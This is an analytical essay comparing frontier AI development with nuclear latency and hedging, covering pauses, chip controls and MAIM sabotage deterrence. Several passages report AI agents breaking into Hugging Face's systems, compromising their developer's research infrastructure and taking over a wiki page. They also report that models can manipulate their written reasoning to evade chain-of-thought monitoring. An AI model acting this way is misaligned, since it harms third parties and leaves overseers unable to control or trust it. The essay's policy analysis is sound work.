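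The drafts also differ on how quickly a member should be able to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time in which an outsider could build a rival data center, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead. The 2025 draft treaty specifies twelve months, which gives members more protection from each other but could let an outsider overtake them before they can leave.

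A working pause would make AI much more like the nuclear cases. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Like latent nuclear states, both would then be able to build something they had agreed not to build. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, still favors adding chips during the slowdown, partly so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. The post calls these chips "dry tinder" because they would make a renewed race faster if the agreement failed, and it puts the chance of a serious breakdown within ten years at about 50 percent. To address this risk, the scenario places new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy its own data centers before the other seized them.

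## Where does the comparison with hedging fail?

### Developers announce their goal

Governments that hedge avoid committing to build a bomb, while frontier AI developers announce what they intend to build and sometimes when. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI had already met an earlier goal, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Swedish scientists also had schedules, but these started from a government decision to build a bomb, and the government never made that decision.

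Of Narang's strategies, sheltered pursuit may describe AI companies best, since a company can continue only while its government values the results more than it fears them. Sprinting also seems close. A 2024 NDU Press review of Narang's book describes it as openly building the bomb as fast as a state's economy and science allow. But sprinters are states that others can't stop, and no company is in that position. The American government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 and could presumably do the same to OpenAI.

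OpenAI's aims are more conditional than the date suggests. The company admits that it doesn't know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and it doesn't think rapid progress toward it is necessarily desirable. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects and hopes for more voluntary slowdowns until developers share safety standards. But he also thinks the need for defenses is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

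These pauses make OpenAI a more cautious sprinter, but not a hedger. Erlander waited to see whether Sweden should have a bomb at all, whereas OpenAI paused until it could continue more safely. The objection therefore holds for the leading developers, but it is weaker for followers. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach the most advanced AI first and expect to make better use of it afterward. Such a country would stay close behind without trying to lead, though it would still intend to develop the most advanced AI itself.

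### AI pays through use

A government can get much of the benefit of a nuclear weapon without using it, and perhaps some of the benefit without building it, but AI earns money only when someone runs it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI, like that of engines or electricity, depends on how well it performs. A developer that stops at some level of capability gives up the income from every later improvement, which its competitors may collect instead.

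OpenAI's records show how hard it is to hold back even one model. On 7 August 2026, early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led the company to confine work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. But researchers found other uses for the chips, and the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent. That made up for about 85 percent of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Sweden did not have this problem in 1966, because it had never built a plutonium plant that would have sat idle if the country decided against nuclear weapons.

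One reply is that nuclear latency also earns money through civilian use. An enrichment plant can sell reactor fuel, so perhaps everyday AI corresponds to the fuel and only some further step corresponds to the bomb. A developer could then sell coding help indefinitely while refusing to let AI run its research unsupervised. This reply works only if the developer can stop at some level of capability and still make a profit, but AI models keep gaining customers as they become more capable, unlike uranium as it is enriched further.

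Countries may still be able to stop short of the frontier. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that open models slightly behind the frontier will be good enough for most business and military purposes. Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than inventing them. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could forgo the newest models for a few years without losing much, though a company that sells access to those models could not.

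### Harm before any threshold

Analysts of nuclear hedging try to learn what a government intends, because an enrichment plant can lead to a nuclear attack only if someone decides to build a weapon and use it. AI can cause harm without such a decision. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Kahn also describes evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, a takeover the company had not disclosed.

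Such accidents may become harder to catch. Developers check for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Pachocki warns that this check is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate what they write and sometimes complete long tasks without writing any reasoning. Modern War Institute finds no nuclear equivalent to this problem, because nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people.

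Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries prepared for accidents and disruption could gain more from AI over time than those that only try to build the most advanced systems. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some complex systems will occasionally fail however carefully people run them. If Jackson is right, a country's position depends partly on how well it copes with failures, which no measure of latency includes.

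A reactor accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011 is a different kind of event from a nuclear attack, while the break-in at Hugging Face was much the same event that a hostile hacker might have caused. This difference weakens the comparison with hedging more than the comparison with latency, because a capable AI system can be dangerous whatever its owner wants. Intent still matters afterward, because a government that suffers an attack has to decide whether to retaliate. Pachocki thinks the line between human misuse and an AI's own misbehavior is starting to blur.

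### Companies do much of the building

Most explanations of nuclear behavior are about governments, but in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Way and Weeks think personalist rulers want a bomb partly because they fear invasion and distrust their generals, worries a chief executive doesn't have. Narang first asks whether a state faces an acute threat, which makes little sense to ask about a company whose main threat is losing customers. A developer that pauses alone may also fall behind quickly, while a state can live without a bomb for decades.

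Some employees of these companies want governments to solve this problem. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that thousands of AI company employees asked Washington to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) suggests that a government might let companies go ahead because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. A country could then have a company that has chosen its goal and a government that has decided nothing. Narang's scheme can't describe this combination because it gives each state one strategy at a time.

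Companies also took part in the nuclear cases. Swedish firms part-owned AB Atomenergi, and Japanese power companies paid for much of Japan's reprocessing. In this respect, Japan and Sweden are better precedents for AI than the wartime American bomb program. But those companies wanted electricity, and the dangerous capability was a by-product, whereas OpenAI wants the dangerous capability itself, an automated researcher.

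A government can also take responsibility for what its companies do. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for their private companies' activities, and suggest a similar rule for AI. Until such a rule exists, a researcher would have to record a government's policy and its companies' policies separately. Outsiders already have to consider the two separately. Mueller notes, for example, that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control a very advanced AI built by an American company.

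### Copies, chips and fissile material

Fissile material can't be copied, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards with further training. By contrast, the usual measures of latency assume that a state builds its capability gradually and that outsiders see at least part of the work.

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, and two countries already control most of the computing power behind frontier models. Chip production is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

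AI Frontiers doubts that this bottleneck will last. Smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make comparable ones. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given model needs, which is why training compute has become a weak measure of capability. Nobody can name a number of chips equivalent to the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but a chip looks the same whether it has trained a translation program or a hacking agent.

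Chips are arguably more like centrifuges than like plutonium, because they are reusable machines and the model is what they produce. Controls on chips can slow a country that wants to train its own frontier model or run one at large scale, but they do much less to stop it from running a single copy of someone else's.

Klyman and Piliero understate how much civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. They describe reprocessing as unique to bomb-making and without any peaceful purpose, yet Japan spent decades reprocessing fuel for its reactors. Still, the overlap is smaller than in AI.

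In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, would put less effort into preventing the spread of models. She recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Defenders could use that time to repair software or improve medical screening. Because this approach takes the spread of models as given, the quantity to measure is how far followers lag behind the frontier.

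### Decisions that historians could date

AI development does include some large, distinct decisions. A developer has to commit thousands of chips to a big training run for months and decide whether to release the result. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, although it was the first model the company had rated a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI insists that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. A researcher could ask who made each decision, under what pressure, and who objected. Researchers would also have far more cases to study than the 17 nuclear programs whose start Way and Weeks could analyze.

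Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like a nuclear test, but it spreads a capability the developer already has. A government's decision to start a crash AI program would be much closer to a decision to build a bomb. A head of government would probably have to approve the program with little precedent and no reliable estimate of the outcome. Hymans expects a leader's basic beliefs to matter most under these conditions, so findings about personalist rulers and former rebels might be useful, though nobody has tested them on AI.

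Handing AI research over to AI, the step that many safety researchers fear most, may happen without anyone deciding on it. OpenAI found that before June 2026 its research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Individual researchers could easily have brought about this change by starting more agents, without anyone deciding that agents should work most of the hours.

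The bomb-decision approach can help explain why a developer released a model or why a government started a crash program, but it is much less useful for explaining how AI became capable enough for those decisions to matter. A history of Japan's weapons decisions is similarly limited in explaining how Japan became able to build nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The lack of a clear threshold makes it hard to stop a rival in time. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI. The rivals could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities.

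In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give two reasons for expecting states to act this way. First, no state could trust a rival that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Second, frontier projects are easy to attack. They need huge data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, their security is often lax, and a powerful state could block their chip supply for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program because the attack would come before the weapon exists. MAIM would therefore not need the threat of retaliation that ordinary nuclear deterrence is based on.

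Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. OpenAI had not reached that line in the summer of 2026, according to its own figures. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. But OpenAI wants an automated researcher by 2028, which is supposed to work under human supervision. If it arrives, a foreign government would have to judge whether the supervision is real, probably without access to the company.

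MIRI expects developers to approach such a line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Iran's enrichment also rose in steps, but inspectors could measure each one. MIRI also argues that the proposal by Hendrycks and his coauthors is circular, since they hope the threat of sabotage will force rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a rival could miss a real advance or sabotage a project that was doing nothing unusual.

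Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is a fair point about the race, but the cyberattack example works because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company's move from AI-assisted to autonomous research might not be noticeable from outside.

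Critics also doubt that the threat would be strong enough. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that obeys the threat loses its AI program, which is also what it would lose in an attack. A simple calculation makes the problem clearer. Suppose success is worth V, the project costs K, sabotage stops it with probability p, and the saboteur also does further damage worth C. If giving up is worth nothing, a country gains by going ahead when

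(1 − p)V > K + pC

If V is 100, K is 10 and sabotage has an even chance of success, C must be at least 80 to deter the country, so the attackers would have to threaten damage almost as great as the prize. If sabotage worked nine times out of ten, they would not need to threaten any further damage.

MIRI thinks sabotage is much less reliable than that. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. MIRI concludes that deterrence would have to rely on attacks against targets outside AI, which are far more likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly suggests that if developers learned to resist covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja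 answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because protecting the project would take money and time. That raises K in the calculation.

Recent attacks show that data centers are vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted banking and payments for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks Iran wanted to create doubts about the region's AI plans and failed. The attacks took place during a war and were not meant to stop a frontier model, so they are weak evidence of whether a state would start a conflict to stop one.

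MIRI would move the red line back to chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see. This would make the threat easier to carry out, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless AI. Other researchers want to make attacks less attractive instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. These proposals conflict with MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. Under MAIM, each side's vulnerability is supposed to reassure the other.

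### Rejecting the nuclear comparison altogether

Some writers think the whole comparison does harm. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that it was distorting the debate about regulation. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's research center CISAC, warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Others still use the comparison. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby recently called in Foreign Affairs for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Washington Free Beacon notes.

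The critics mostly want different rules. AI Frontiers prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero favor agreements about behavior, modeled on a Cold War agreement that required American and Soviet ships to give notice of dangerous maneuvers. Countries could give similar notice of large training runs. Vaynman and Volpe think inspections thorough enough to verify limits on AI would expose too many military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on markers, such as distinct hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI.

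None of this rules out AI capability building up much as nuclear latency did. One of AI Frontiers' main arguments, that the value of AI increases by degrees, supports measuring capability as a level. The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology weakens the comparison more. A latent nuclear state is close to having one particular weapon, while a country with advanced AI is close to many different things, some of them harmless. Pruet and colleagues observe that general-purpose advances have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their examples include the marine chronometer, which let ships find their longitude, and the electric telegraph.

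That makes electricity or the telegraph a better guide to how AI may spread through an economy. But neither can act on its own or help design its successor, so they offer little guidance on accidents like the one at Hugging Face or on the automation of AI research.
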